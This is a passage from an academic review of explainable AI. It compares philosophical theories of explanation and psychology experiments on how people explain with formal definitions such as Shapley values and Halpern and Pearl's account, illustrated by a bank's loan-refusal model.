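An explainer who knows exactly what a recipient believes may still misjudge what she can work out from those beliefs. In Halpern and Pearl's framework, a person knows every mathematical truth, because it holds in every setting she could consider possible. This is a problem for explanations of AI systems, because a neural network's output follows from its parameters and input by arithmetic. Someone who had both would count as already knowing the output, even if it would take her centuries to calculate.

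Halpern's 2024 paper addresses the problem by letting K include impossible settings, in which a mathematical truth is false. As an example, he asks why 4373 is the sum of two squares. One answer is the calculation 62² + 23² = 3844 + 529 = 4373. Another uses Fermat's theorem that an odd prime is the sum of two squares if and only if it leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. A person who hasn't checked whether 4373 is prime can consider a setting in which it isn't prime.

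Relative to her epistemic state, the fact that 4373 is a prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 is a full explanation, while the calculation is only a partial one. The calculation is sufficient, but it isn't a cause in some settings she considers possible, because 4373 would still be the sum of two squares there even if that equation were false. This agrees with the common intuition that the theorem explains more than the sum does. It also fits Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view that the complete record of a network's calculation isn't a good explanation of its output.

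Deciding which impossible settings to include still requires a judgment about what the person finds obvious. Halpern, for instance, assumes that the person knows the remainder but not whether the number is prime. Chakraborti and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming that the human can find the optimal plan as well as the robot can. Shvo and colleagues allow for recipients with limited reasoning, including humans, but don't specify how such recipients revise their beliefs.

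An explanation can fail even when both people reason well and share knowledge. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) models what people know as networks of connected concepts. To explain something, the explainer has to find a path to it from a concept that both people have, within a limited time. Even if such a path exists, the two may run out of time or reasonably give up before finding it. For example, the applicant may have once been a guarantor for her brother's apartment, and so understand why a lender would want one. A loan officer who doesn't know this might spend the whole appointment trying to explain credit risk to her.

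## How do people explain things to one another?

Philosophers argued for decades about whether an explanation needs a listener before anyone used the term XAI. Psychologists have also run experiments on how people explain things to each other. Both kinds of work are relevant to whether the definition should include the recipient, although facts about how people behave don't by themselves determine what counts as an explanation.

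### Explanation as deduction

In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim held that explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and particular facts. In one of their examples, someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, and the mercury drops briefly before it rises. The facts are that the thermometer is a glass tube containing mercury and that it went into hot water. The laws describe how heat spreads and how much glass and mercury expand. Together, the facts and laws imply that the glass will warm up and expand first, which leaves more room for the mercury. Hempel and Oppenheim required the deduction to be valid and to need at least one law, and the laws and facts to be true and empirically testable.

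None of these conditions involves a listener. Hempel knew that people explain things to one another, but he wanted a concept of explanation that did not depend on people. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), he compared explanation to mathematical proof. A proof that satisfies one student may baffle another, yet mathematicians can define a valid proof without mentioning students.

If the bank's rule can stand in for a law, the applicant's refusal follows from the rule, her low income and her missing guarantor. But it also follows from the true generalisation that the model refuses everyone with low debt, a low income and no guarantor. The conditions don't rule out mentioning her debt, even though it didn't contribute to the refusal. Wesley Salmon raised this problem in 1971 with the example of a man who takes his wife's contraceptive pills. No man who takes them becomes pregnant,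 so the deduction is valid, but the pills don't explain why he isn't pregnant.

Deduction can also run in the wrong direction. Given the angle of the sun, someone can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, or the height from the shadow, but only the first deduction seems to explain anything. Gärdenfors's definition had a similar fault, since under it a rejection letter could count as an explanation of a refusal. According to Miller, most researchers no longer accept the deductive model as a theory of everyday explanation.

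### Van Fraassen's why-questions

Salmon responded to these problems by requiring explanations to cite causes. Bas van Fraassen instead brought in the context in which someone asks for an explanation. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), he defined an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and a why-question as a set of three things:

Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩.

P is the topic, the fact the question is about. X is the contrast class, which contains P and its alternatives. R is the relevance relation, which specifies the sort of answer the questioner wants. An answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A", where A is true and bears relation R to P and X.

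The words of a question usually leave X and R open. "Why did the model refuse her?" might mean "why did it refuse her and not approve her?" or "why did it refuse her and not her neighbour?" The questioner might want to know which inputs led to the refusal, why the bank adopted the rule or how her income came to be so low. Context settles which question the questioner means. Some questions don't arise, such as why the model refused her and not her neighbour when it refused both.

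Van Fraassen used this account to argue that even the direction of explanation can depend on context. He told a story about a tower whose owner had sworn that its shadow would reach a certain terrace at sunset. When a visitor asks why the tower is so tall, the length of its shadow seems a good answer. A natural reply is that the explanation is the owner's wish for a long shadow, which came before the tower and helped cause it.

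Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon made a more general objection in *Van Fraassen on Explanation* (1987), which is that the definition places no restriction on R. They imagined someone asking why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 and not on another day, with "astral influence" as the relevance relation. A true description of the positions of the stars and planets at his birth would then count as an answer. With the right choice of R, almost any truth can explain any other. If R links the day of the week the applicant was born to the model's output, the fact that she was born on a Tuesday explains why she was refused.

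Van Fraassen had written that only scientifically relevant factors can explain anything, and that context selects among them. This would exclude astrology, but the restriction comes from science, not from the questioner. Kitcher and Salmon thought he still needed to say which relevance relations are genuine, which is much of what earlier theories of explanation had tried to do. In their view, he had described how context affects explanation but had not shown that explanation depends only on context.

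### Explaining as an act

Peter Achinstein's *The Nature of Explanation* (1983) begins with the act of explaining. In his account, a person explains something by saying or writing words, intending to make it understandable. More precisely, she intends her audience to know that her words express a correct answer to a question. Achinstein treated the explanation itself, the product of this act, as a pair consisting of the answer and the type of act.

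He included the act because people can use the same sentence for different purposes. A clerk might say "her income is low and she has no guarantor" to explain a refusal, while a colleague might say it to criticise her for having applied. Miller describes a related example from the psychologists Charles Antaki and Ivan Leudar, "the water is hot because the central heating is on". This is an explanation if the listener already accepts that the water is hot, but an argument intended to convince her if she doubts it.

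Achinstein's definition requires the explainer to intend to produce understanding, but not to succeed. A clerk who sincerely tries to explain the refusal to a confused applicant has explained it, though perhaps badly. But an algorithm that prints {L, N} has no intentions, so on this account someone else, such as the clerk who passes on the result, has to explain it.

### Lewis on selecting from a fixed history

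Lewis's theory falls between Hempel's and van Fraassen's. On his view, the causal history of an event is objective, and listeners influence only which part of it an explainer should mention. *Causal Explanation* describes how a contrast guides this choice. Asked why he had visited Melbourne in 1979 and not Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, Lewis could answer that Monash University had invited him. The invitation was a cause of his visit, and presumably would not have been a cause of a visit to any of the other cities. His liking for places with good friends, good philosophy and plenty of trains was also a cause, but it would be a poor answer because it would have been just as much a cause of his going elsewhere.

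For Lewis, changing the contrast changes which causes are worth mentioning but doesn't add any causes. Kitcher and Salmon's objection can't arise, because the applicant's birthday isn't in the causal history of the decision to refuse her. But Lewis's theory covers only causal explanation of events, so it doesn't cover Halpern's example of why 4373 is the sum of two squares.

### Facts and foils

Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences and highlighted four findings that he thought most AI researchers didn't know. Explanations are contrastive, people select a few causes from many, they prefer causes to statistics, and explaining is social.

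To describe contrasts, Miller adopted the philosopher Peter Lipton's terms "fact", for what happened, and "foil", for the alternative that didn't. Suppose someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a bad one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that just as well. Lipton proposed that an answer should cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the history of the foil. If the model approved a neighbour who, like the applicant, has low debt and a low income, the answer for the applicant is that he has a guarantor and she doesn't.

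Explaining can be easier when the question names a specific alternative. In Miller's example of a program that sorts pictures of arthropods, having six legs is enough to explain why the program chose "beetle" over "spider", even though bees and flies have six too. Without a specific alternative, a complete answer would also have to mention eyes, wings and the lack of a stinger. Lipton argued that treating "why P?" as "why P rather than not-P?" doesn't help, because not-P covers every alternative and the answer would have to include all the causes of P.

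Seth Chin-Parker and Julie Cantelon tested whether people use contrasts when they explain categories. They asked some participants to describe robots and others to explain why the robots belonged to a particular category. The participants who described the robots mentioned significantly more features. Those who explained the categories concentrated on features that distinguished one category from another.

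This supports the idea that contrasts guide people's explanations, but not the stronger claim that every why-question has a foil, which the philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber reject. They distinguish contrasts between two properties of one object, between two objects, and between one object at two times. They also recognise questions with no contrast. People usually ask these out of curiosity, and answering them requires an unbroken chain of causes. Contrastive questions tend to follow a surprise.

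### Which causes people select

Even a short story contains far more causes than anyone would mention. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky wrote one about a Mr. Jones, who dies when a truck hits his car. He had driven through a yellow light, and the truck's teenage driver was on drugs. Miller reports that the psychologist Denis Hilton later diagrammed the story's causes and found over 20 events and 30 causes in a few paragraphs.

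In one version of the story, Jones took an unusual route home to enjoy the view, and in the other he took his normal route but left early. Kahneman and Tversky asked participants to imagine being in Jones's family and to complete a sentence beginning "if only". Participants more often changed the route in the first version and the departure time in the second. When told to take the side of the truck driver's family instead, they more often changed something the driver had done. The reader's point of view affected which causes came to mind, even though the causes in the story were the same.

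Other experiments found that people focus on deliberate and inappropriate actions. Vittorio Girotto and colleagues described a Mr. Bianchi who gets home too late to save his wife after stopping at a bar and running into several unavoidable delays. Participants overwhelmingly imagined him not stopping at the bar, wherever the stop came in the sequence. Rachel McCloy and Ruth Byrne used a similar story in which all the delays were avoidable, and participants were more likely to name an inappropriate delay, such as stopping for a burger, as a cause than an appropriate one.

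In *Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution* (1986), Hilton and Ben Slugoski proposed that people explain an event by citing an abnormal condition, one that sets it apart from the cases they would normally expect. For example, people explain the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger by citing its faulty seals. The explosion also required oxygen in the atmosphere, but oxygen is present at successful launches too.

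Hilton and Slugoski's theory challenged an older one from the psychologist Harold Kelley, who thought people find causes much as statisticians do, by observing what varies with what. Kelley's theory used three kinds of information: whether other people react to a thing in the same way, whether this person reacts in the same way to other things, and whether this person always reacts to the thing in this way. Hilton and Slugoski argued that such information matters because it provides contrast cases. In their first experiment, people's general knowledge affected how informative they found it. "Most customers also bought something", for example, is hardly informative to someone who already knows how shops work. In their second experiment, these differences in informativeness predicted which causes people named.

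### Causes and statistics

Miller's third finding, which he called "probabilities probably don't matter", was that citing a statistical relationship explains less than citing a cause. He added that truth and likelihood do matter. Suppose a student asks her teacher why she got only 50% in an exam. If the teacher says that most students got about 50%, the student will still want to know why they did, and why she did. Similarly, the loan model refuses three of the four kinds of applicant with a low income, but this doesn't tell the applicant why it refused her.

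Ahn, Bailenson and Gordon, in *An Explanation Of The Conjunction Fallacy And The Discounting Principle*, argue that people look for a mechanism, the process that connects a cause to its effect, and build a coherent story around it. John Leddo and colleagues found that participants rated "Fred was hungry and had money in his pocket" as a more likely explanation of his trip to a restaurant than "Fred was hungry". This is an error, because two things can't be more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. The search for a coherent story could explain the error, since hunger and money together make a better story than hunger alone.

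The evidence that people disregard probability is weaker than Miller's label suggests. Stephen Read and Amy Marcus-Newhall told participants about Cheryl, who had gained weight and felt tired and nauseous. Participants preferred the explanation that she was pregnant to one in which she had stopped exercising, had mononucleosis and had caught a stomach virus. But if the four causes are about equally common, pregnancy is also much more probable than the other three occurring together. Tania Lombrozo therefore ran similar experiments in which she told some participants how common each disease was. Many still chose a single cause when a combination was more likely, but the preference weakened, and it weakened further when she told them the probability of the combination itself. People seem to use simplicity as a substitute for probabilities they don't have or can't easily combine.

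### Explanation as conversation

Miller's fourth finding draws heavily on Hilton's work. In *A Conversational Model of Causal Explanation*, Hilton (1991) emphasises contrast cases, reasoning about what would otherwise have happened, and the constraints of conversation. Miller describes two stages in the model. The explainer first works out why something happened, as a doctor makes a diagnosis. He then explains it to the listener to resolve a puzzle in her mind by filling a gap in what she knows.

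Hilton argued that the second stage follows the ordinary rules of conversation. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice had grouped these rules, which he called maxims, under four headings:

| Heading | What the speaker should do | An explanation that breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | give as much information as the listener needs, and no more | reading the client's form back to a loan officer who has it open |
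| Quality | say only what she believes and has evidence for | blaming the applicant's debts because she expects it |
| Relation | be relevant | telling the applicant how many loans the bank made last year |
| Manner | be clear, brief and orderly | telling her that the value of L ∧ N was 1 |

The loan examples in the last column are new. They show that quality depends only on the speaker's beliefs and evidence, while quantity depends on what the listener already knows, relation on what she has asked, and manner on which words she understands.

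Grice also observed that listeners assume a speaker is following the rules, and draw conclusions from this. Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger showed that this assumption can make extra information harmful. They asked participants to predict the grades of a student called David, who spent either 3 or 31 hours a week studying. Participants who also read irrelevant facts about him made less extreme predictions, higher for the David who studied 3 hours and lower for the one who studied 31. When Tetlock and colleagues told some participants in a later study that the facts had been chosen at random, the effect disappeared. This suggests that the others had treated the facts as relevant because someone seemed to have chosen to mention them. An applicant who hears that her debt is low, her income is low and she has no guarantor might likewise assume that all three facts contributed to her refusal.

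Small differences in wording can also convey the speaker's opinion. Bertram Malle and colleagues compared "she went back because the key is in the house" with "she went back because she thinks the key is in the house". Both give the same reason, but the first suggests that the speaker agrees with her. A clerk who says "because your income is low" similarly endorses the bank's data, while one who says "because the model has your income down as low" does not.

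Conversation also lets an explainer check whether the listener has understood. The philosopher Douglas Walton proposed ending an explanation with an examination, in which the explainer asks questions that the listener can't answer just by repeating what she has heard. The clerk might ask the applicant whether the model would approve her brother, who has a low income, low debt and a guarantor.

### Adapting to what the listener knows

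Slugoski and colleagues (1993), in *Attribution in Conversational Context*, tested whether explainers take account of what their listeners know. Participants read a police report describing George, who had been charged with assault after a fight at school, and the circumstances of the fight. Each participant then explained why George had committed the assault to a listener, who was a researcher posing as another participant. Some explainers heard that the listener already knew about George, others that the listener knew about the circumstances, and others that the listener knew about neither.

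Explainers tended to choose an abnormal factor that they thought the listener didn't know about. They could describe what George was like or what the circumstances were, whichever the listener didn't already know. A second experiment replicated the basic finding and showed that explainers changed their account of the same event depending on what they believed the listener knew.

The second experiment also measured self-monitoring, the tendency to watch how one comes across and adjust to other people. Earlier work had predicted that high self-monitors would tailor their explanations more. Slugoski and colleagues found that they were no more likely to do so than low self-monitors, and if anything less likely. Tailoring may therefore depend more on ordinary conversational habits than on a concern for making a good impression.

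*Unconfounding Common Ground* argues that experiments on shared knowledge should keep the information the same and vary only whether the speaker and listener share it. Otherwise, speakers may be responding to different information, which is a common weakness in this research. Slugoski and colleagues' design avoids it because all the explainers had read about both George and the fight. But telling them what the listener knew also drew their attention to part of the report, and some may have avoided repeating that part without thinking much about the listener's mind.

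People adapt their explanations to the recipient's attitudes and interests as well as to the recipient's knowledge. Todorov, Lalljee and Hirst (2000), in *Communication context, explanation, and social judgment*, had participants explain a boy's violent behaviour to either a strict disciplinarian or someone permissive, and found that the explanations varied with the recipient. In *Telling what they want to know*, college students explained mass murders in a questionnaire from a researcher described as either a social scientist or a personality psychologist. The students tailored their explanations to what they took to be the researcher's interests.

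### What listeners infer from the choice of cause

If speakers choose causes in predictable ways, a listener can learn from which cause they choose. *Inference From Explanation* (Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg, 2021) gives the example of Suzy, who needs to pass tests in both anatomy and physiology to get into medical school. Her flatmate knows she is good at one subject and bad at the other, but can't remember which. When Suzy says "I got into med school because I passed anatomy!", the flatmate can guess that anatomy was the subject she expected to fail.

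In their first experiment, participants watched animations in which balls A and B each had to get past a blocker to reach ball E. One blocker let balls through 80% of the time and the other only 20%. For some participants, both balls had to hit E to send it through a gate. For others, either ball was enough. Another version made the abnormal event forbidden rather than unlikely. It replaced the balls with two employees, one of whom had orders to stay out of an office. A motion detector went off when both of them came in, or when either did.

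Participants saw both events happen and chose which one better explained the outcome. They then heard which cause a fictional participant called Ben had chosen in a similar scene, and used a slider to indicate whether that cause had been normal (0) or abnormal (100). In the second experiment, participants knew whether Ben's cause was normal and inferred whether the outcome needed both causes (100) or only one (0). Kirfel and colleagues recruited 210 people online for the first experiment and 213 for the second, and excluded 56 and 70 respectively for failing checks on attention and understanding.

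| | Both causes needed | Either cause enough |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (154 people): chose the abnormal cause | 89% | 32% |
| Experiment 1: average judgement that Ben's cause was abnormal | 85 | 41 |
| Experiment 2 (143 people): chose the abnormal cause | 87% | 33% |

People therefore didn't always prefer abnormal causes, contrary to earlier theories. When either cause was enough, most chose the normal one. Listeners followed the same pattern, but they were much less certain when either cause was enough, with an average judgement close to the midpoint of 50.

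In the second experiment, the average judgement that both causes were needed was 74 when Ben had cited the abnormal cause and 27 when he had cited the normal one. Kirfel and colleagues showed that these figures are close to what a listener would get by asking what she would have said herself. If she considers the two structures equally likely, the probability that both causes were needed, given that Ben cited the abnormal one, is

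(0.87 × 0.5) / (0.87 × 0.5 + 0.33 × 0.5) = 0.725.

The inferences were strongest among the 80 participants who had themselves chosen the abnormal cause when both causes were needed and the normal cause when either was enough.

People may follow this pattern because they point to the cause that would be most useful to control. Suppose both balls are needed. Ensuring that the unlikely ball gets through raises the chance of the outcome from 0 to 0.8, while ensuring that the likely ball does raises it only from 0 to 0.2. If either ball is enough, controlling the likely one makes the bigger difference. But listeners could infer just as much from the opposite preferences if everyone shared them, so this pattern may exist for reasons other than communication.

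An explainer who doesn't follow the pattern can mislead people with a true statement. Suppose a bank's model refuses an applicant because she has a low income and no guarantor, and neither problem alone would have led to a refusal. Most of the bank's applicants have low incomes, but nearly all have guarantors. A clerk would probably say that the model refused her because she had no guarantor. A program that always named the first relevant item on the form might cite her income instead. A listener who knew that both problems were necessary for the refusal might then conclude that low incomes were rare among the bank's applicants.

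These experiments used very simple causal structures. *Causal Inference from Explanation* (2024) lists this as a limitation, along with allowing speakers to cite only one cause. The loan rule combines both structures, because a refusal requires either high debt or two other problems together. In *Show and tell*, Nam, Hughes and colleagues have since begun to study how people learn causal structures from observations and explanations together.

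### Does adapting an explanation make it relative?

The experiments give good evidence that people adapt explanations to their listeners. Miller goes further and says that explanations are contextual. But Lewis could accept all the experimental results, because George's character and the circumstances of the fight contributed to the assault no matter who was listening. Explainers chose the part of this history that their listener lacked.

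The results on contrasts make explanation relative to a question, which is different from making it relative to a person. Two people who ask why the model refused the applicant and approved her neighbour should get the same answer, even if they know different things. Slugoski and colleagues' results seem harder to explain this way, because everyone answered the same question about George. But the listeners may have had different foils in mind. A listener who knows that George is aggressive may wonder why he attacked someone on that day and not on others, while one who knows what happened that day may wonder why he reacted violently when other people would not have. If so, the listener's knowledge affects the explanation by changing the question.

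A greater difficulty for Lewis is that norms may affect how people judge causes, not only which causes they mention. When two causes are both necessary, people rate the abnormal one as more of a cause. Some philosophers and psychologists conclude that the everyday concept of causation is partly about who is responsible. Kirfel and colleagues doubt that this explains their results with balls, which nobody would blame for anything. Even if it were true, causal explanation would depend on what a community considers normal, and the causes would still be the same for two listeners from that community who knew different things.

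These studies don't show whether the recipient belongs in the definition of an explanation. Participants gave explanations, chose between them or rated them. If people give a low rating to a true account that tells the listener nothing new, they may consider it a bad explanation or not an explanation at all, and researchers would have to find out which. Even a clear result would only show how people use the word, and an engineer or regulator might still have good reasons to define it differently.

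The definition also can't simply include every way people adapt their explanations. In Slugoski and colleagues' study, explainers told listeners something the listeners didn't know. In Todorov and colleagues' study, explainers gave different accounts of a boy's violence depending on the listener's attitude to discipline. They may have been telling people what they wanted to hear, which is close to Herman's worry about explanations of models. People do both when they explain, so a definition that accepts one and rejects the other needs some reason besides the fact that people do it.

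## How well do the formal definitions match human explanation?

A definition can differ from everyday practice without being wrong, since people who explain things also flatter their listeners and misjudge probabilities. But some differences would matter to anyone who received the explanation. The table compares six definitions with the four habits that Miller highlighted. It splits his finding that explanation is social into two columns, one for the recipient's prior knowledge and one for exchange in conversation, and adds a column for truth. A definition gets a "Yes" only if it already includes the feature.

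| Definition | Contrast | Selection among causes | Causes, not probabilities | Prior knowledge | Conversation | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abductive explanations | no | partly | yes | no | no | yes |
| Shapley values | partly | no | partly | no | no | yes |
| Mechanistic explanations | no | partly | yes | no | no | yes |
| Halpern and Pearl | no | partly | yes | yes | no | optional |
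| Model reconciliation | partly | partly | partly | yes | no | yes |
| Jung and Nardelli | no | partly | no | yes | no | no |

### Entries open to dispute

Shapley values get "partly" for contrast because the answer depends on the reference. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018) asked what the contribution is compared to in importance scores generally. For example, if a classifier accepts only loan applicants with a valid salary, the importance of salary has to be measured against some other valid salary, and it is unclear which. With images, comparing each pixel with grey makes grey pixels seem to have no effect, while comparing the image with a blurred copy makes the classifier seem to ignore colour. A Shapley value is contrastive if its reference is one approved applicant, but not if its reference is the average of all eight kinds, because then the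 applicant isn't compared with anybody in particular.

The choice of v also determines whether a Shapley value measures causes. Some versions give credit to inputs that the model never uses, because those inputs are correlated with others in the data.

Giving abductive explanations a "yes" for causes is defensible, even though their definition doesn't mention causes. If we treat a model as a table of inputs and outputs, its contrastive explanations are exactly the causes under Halpern's current definition, because both are minimal sets of facts whose change could have changed the outcome. Every input in an abductive explanation also belongs to some contrastive explanation, so it is at least part of a cause.

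Model reconciliation implicitly contrasts the robot's plan with the plan the person expected. Its corrections provide causal knowledge, since they describe what actions require and bring about. However, a correction counts as an explanation if it makes the plan look better to the person, even if it doesn't mention what led the robot to choose that plan.

Jung and Nardelli's measure is marked "no" for truth because any message that varies reliably with the prediction scores well on it. If a listener knew that a clerk always said the opposite of the truth about guarantors, that clerk would convey the same number of bits to the listener as an honest one.

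None of the definitions fully captures how people select causes. Most exclude unnecessary facts or require the smallest or most informative set, but none accounts for which causes are unusual. Halpern's suggestion to prefer the more probable explanation can even favour common causes over rare ones.

### Adding a foil

Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, extended Halpern and Pearl's definition to questions of the form "why P rather than Q?". His main example is a program that classifies arthropods by five features and outputs "unknown" for any combination that isn't in this table:

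| Type | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

Suppose the program labels an image "bee". Changing any one of the five features would have prevented that label, so each is a cause. But someone who expected "fly" learns nothing useful from the legs or the eyes, which are the same in bees and flies.

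Miller defines a contrastive cause as a pair, ⟨X = x, X = y⟩. It lists the same features twice, first with their actual values and then with the values that the foil would need. The pair has to meet five conditions:

- CAC1: X = x is a cause of the fact, or part of one.
- CAC2: The foil didn't happen.
- CAC3: In some altered version of the situation, X = y would be a cause of the foil, or part of one.
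- CAC4: The two halves of the pair have nothing in common.
- CAC5: No larger set of features meets the other conditions.

CAC4 states Lipton's idea that an answer should cite a difference. For "why bee rather than fly?", the definition gives two pairs, ⟨stinger, no stinger⟩ and ⟨four wings, two wings⟩. Removing only the stinger would produce "unknown", because nothing in the table has four wings and no stinger. Miller proved that changing all the contrasting features together produces the foil.

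The philosopher Dennis Temple argued that "why P rather than Q?" just means "why P and not Q?", in which case contrastive questions would need no definition of their own. Miller, following Lipton, replied that people can answer a contrastive question without knowing all the causes. For example, someone who can see only the animal's wings can't give the full cause of the label "bee", but can still correctly say that the program chose "bee" over "fly" because the animal has four wings and not two.

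Miller defined explanations by adding the recipient's epistemic state K to his account of causes. The recipient must accept that the fact happened and the foil didn't. In every setting in K where X = x, the pair must be a contrastive cause, though not necessarily a minimal one. A separate condition requires the pair to be minimal, and the recipient must have been unsure about what it tells her. In one example, a program outputs "unknown" for a spider with seven legs, and the recipient knows how many eyes it has but not how many legs. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, the explanation is that it has seven legs. Miller's explanation of why the output wasn't "spider" adds that it would have needed eight.

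A well-informed recipient may be left with no explanation, as with Halpern and Pearl's original definition. Miller accepted this result in an example about planning, reasoning that the recipient could infer the missing fact without help.

Miller also defined answers to what he called congruent questions, which compare two things that both happened, as in "Why did the loan model refuse the applicant but approve her neighbour?" If the neighbour has low debt, a low income and a guarantor, the answer is her missing guarantor. If he has low debt, an adequate income and no guarantor, the answer is her low income. If he has low debt, an adequate income and a guarantor, the answer includes both her low income and her missing guarantor. Shapley values credit the same inputs when each neighbour is used as the reference. The two cases can also involve different models. Suppose the bank approved the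 applicant last year, when it refused people only for high debt, but refuses her this year although nothing about her has changed. The answer is then the change in the rule.

For the simpler question of why the model refused her rather than approving her, Miller's definition gives the same two answers as the logic-based one: her income and her missing guarantor. It includes no criterion for choosing between them.

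### Ranking causes by how normal they are

People often choose the unusual cause. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) uses a pair of examples to show that a definition that considers only how outcomes depend on facts can't reproduce all such judgements. In one, lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have started the fire. In the other, an assassin decides not to poison a man's coffee, and a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway. Either the assassin's decision or the antidote alone would have kept the man alive. The two cases have the same logical structure. It seems reasonable to call both the lightning and the match causes of the fire, but most people would deny that the antidote caused the man to survive.

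In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) proposed considering only alternatives more normal than what actually happened. Halpern and Hitchcock later developed this into a ranking of worlds, where a world is a complete list of the variables' values. They write s ⪰ s′ if s is at least as normal as s′, and allow some pairs of worlds to be incomparable. "Normal" can mean frequent, morally right, permitted by a rule or working as designed.

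To show that a fact caused an outcome, someone has to describe a world in which the fact is different and the outcome doesn't occur. Halpern and Hitchcock call this world a witness. They accept a witness only if it is at least as normal as the actual world, and they rank causes by their most normal witnesses.

In an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser, a receptionist keeps pens that administrative assistants may take but professors may not. An assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen, and the receptionist then has none left to write down an important message. Participants rated statements about who caused the problem from −3 (completely disagree) to 3 (completely agree). The average was 2.2 for the professor and −1.2 for the assistant. The ranking also makes the professor more of a cause, because a world in which only the assistant takes a pen is more normal than one in which only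 the professor does. Justin Sytsma and colleagues repeated the experiment on a scale from 1 to 7 and found a smaller difference, with averages of 4.05 for the professor and 2.51 for the assistant. When they changed the story so that professors could take pens too, the averages were 3.0 and 3.53.

The same method can rank the applicant's two problems. Suppose most of the bank's applicants have low incomes but nearly all have guarantors. The witness for the missing guarantor is someone with a low income and a guarantor, who is typical of the bank's applicants. The witness for low income is someone with an adequate income and no guarantor, who is less typical than the applicant herself. The missing guarantor therefore ranks first, as it probably would for a clerk. But because the witness for low income is less normal than the actual case, Halpern and Hitchcock's definition also implies that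 her low income wasn't a cause at all, although a higher income would have got her approved. Using normality only to decide which cause to mention first would avoid this.

The ranking doesn't match all of people's choices. In Kirfel and colleagues' experiments, about two thirds of participants chose the normal cause when either cause alone was enough. In Halpern and Hitchcock's framework, showing that one of the two events mattered requires imagining that neither happened. Both events therefore have the same witness and rank equally.

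Halpern and Hitchcock expected the objection that norms would make causation subjective, dependent on context and a matter of values. They replied that the equations describing how facts depend on one another are objective once someone has chosen suitable variables. They considered picking out the cause of a particular outcome a more specialised activity, closely connected with assigning responsibility, and saw no reason why norms shouldn't affect it. They also didn't think all rankings of what is normal were equally good. A lawyer arguing that a defendant caused harm would have to defend her assumptions about what was normal.

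Halpern and Hitchcock's framework is very flexible, however. They describe a neighbour who fails to water someone's flowers, which then die in hot weather. Philosophers disagree about whether her failure was a cause, and Halpern and Hitchcock can represent four different views by changing the ranking or its weight. This flexibility is useful for describing a disagreement, but an explanation system would need an independent way to choose the ranking.

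### Building an explanation together

All six definitions assume that somebody has chosen the question before the explanation begins, but real conversations often start with the wrong question. The applicant might ask why the bank counts her debt as high when it doesn't. A clerk who asked what she believed would learn that she thinks only debt matters, and together they could replace her question with a better one.

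Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*, set out a proposal that treats this as the normal case. The explainer and the recipient build the explanation together, or "co-construct" it. The explainer asks questions to monitor the recipient's understanding, and scaffolds by adjusting the help to match it. What the recipient needs to know emerges during the dialogue, and both can change the explanandum as they go.

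Researchers have formalised parts of this proposal. Henning Wachsmuth and Milad Alshomary built a collection of dialogues and labelled the moves people make in them, such as testing what someone already knows or checking that they have followed. Alshomary and colleagues then used the collection to identify these moves automatically and estimate the quality of an explanation. Others have divided understanding into comprehension (knowing about a topic) and enabledness (being able to act on that knowledge).

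The labels describe what people do in a dialogue, but they don't include a condition like Halpern and Pearl's for when the two people have produced an explanation. They also don't specify which changes to the question are legitimate. The clerk and the applicant could together arrive at a false account.

Fichtel and colleagues tested whether a language model could explain in this way. They analysed data from 277 people who each talked to Llama 3.1 70B for up to 15 minutes about a board game, black holes or sleep. For some participants, the model's instructions defined monitoring and scaffolding and told it to use both. With these instructions, the model more often tested participants' prior knowledge and asked questions to check their understanding, and participants sent it an average of 9.3 messages, compared with 8.2 without them. But it monitored and scaffolded inconsistently and still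 tended towards monologues. The model dates from 2024, so newer ones may do better. The study also didn't test explanations of an AI system's own behaviour.

### Scientific models and everyday explanations

Mittelstadt and colleagues gave a different reason for the gap between AI methods and human explanation. They argued that most methods produce simplified models that imitate a complex one, as LIME does, and that these are closer to scientific models than to everyday explanations. Newton's physics is accurate enough for much everyday engineering, and engineers who know where it fails can use it safely. Experts can use a simplified model of an AI system in the same way, and it can answer more questions than an explanation of a single decision. But a layperson who receives it as *the* explanation may not know where it fails.

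They drew on the philosopher Mary Hesse to describe what such a recipient needs to know. Hesse distinguished the properties that a model shares with its subject, those it doesn't share, and those not yet known to be either. The shortened rule for the loan model, "refuse if debt is high, otherwise approve", is right for seven kinds of applicant and wrong for the eighth. An auditor with the full table knows this. The applicant can see that the rule is wrong about her, but not whether it is right about anyone else.

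Mittelstadt and colleagues recommended contrastive explanations for people affected by decisions, and hoped that these would help people to contest them. In one method, a computer searches for an alternative input c that makes

λ(f(c) − T)² + d(c, x)

as small as possible. Here x is the original input, f is the model, T is the desired output and d measures the distance between the two inputs. The search raises the weight λ to bring the model's output for c close to T. The applicant is one change away from approval in two directions, so the choice of d decides whether she hears about her income or a guarantor. Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledged that a single alternative may not be one that the recipient cares about.

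Their argument fits some of the six definitions better than others. It fits SHAP's estimates and shortened decision trees well. An abductive explanation's guarantee holds for every input, so it isn't an approximation. Model reconciliation doesn't approximate the robot's model either, because each correction has to agree with that model.

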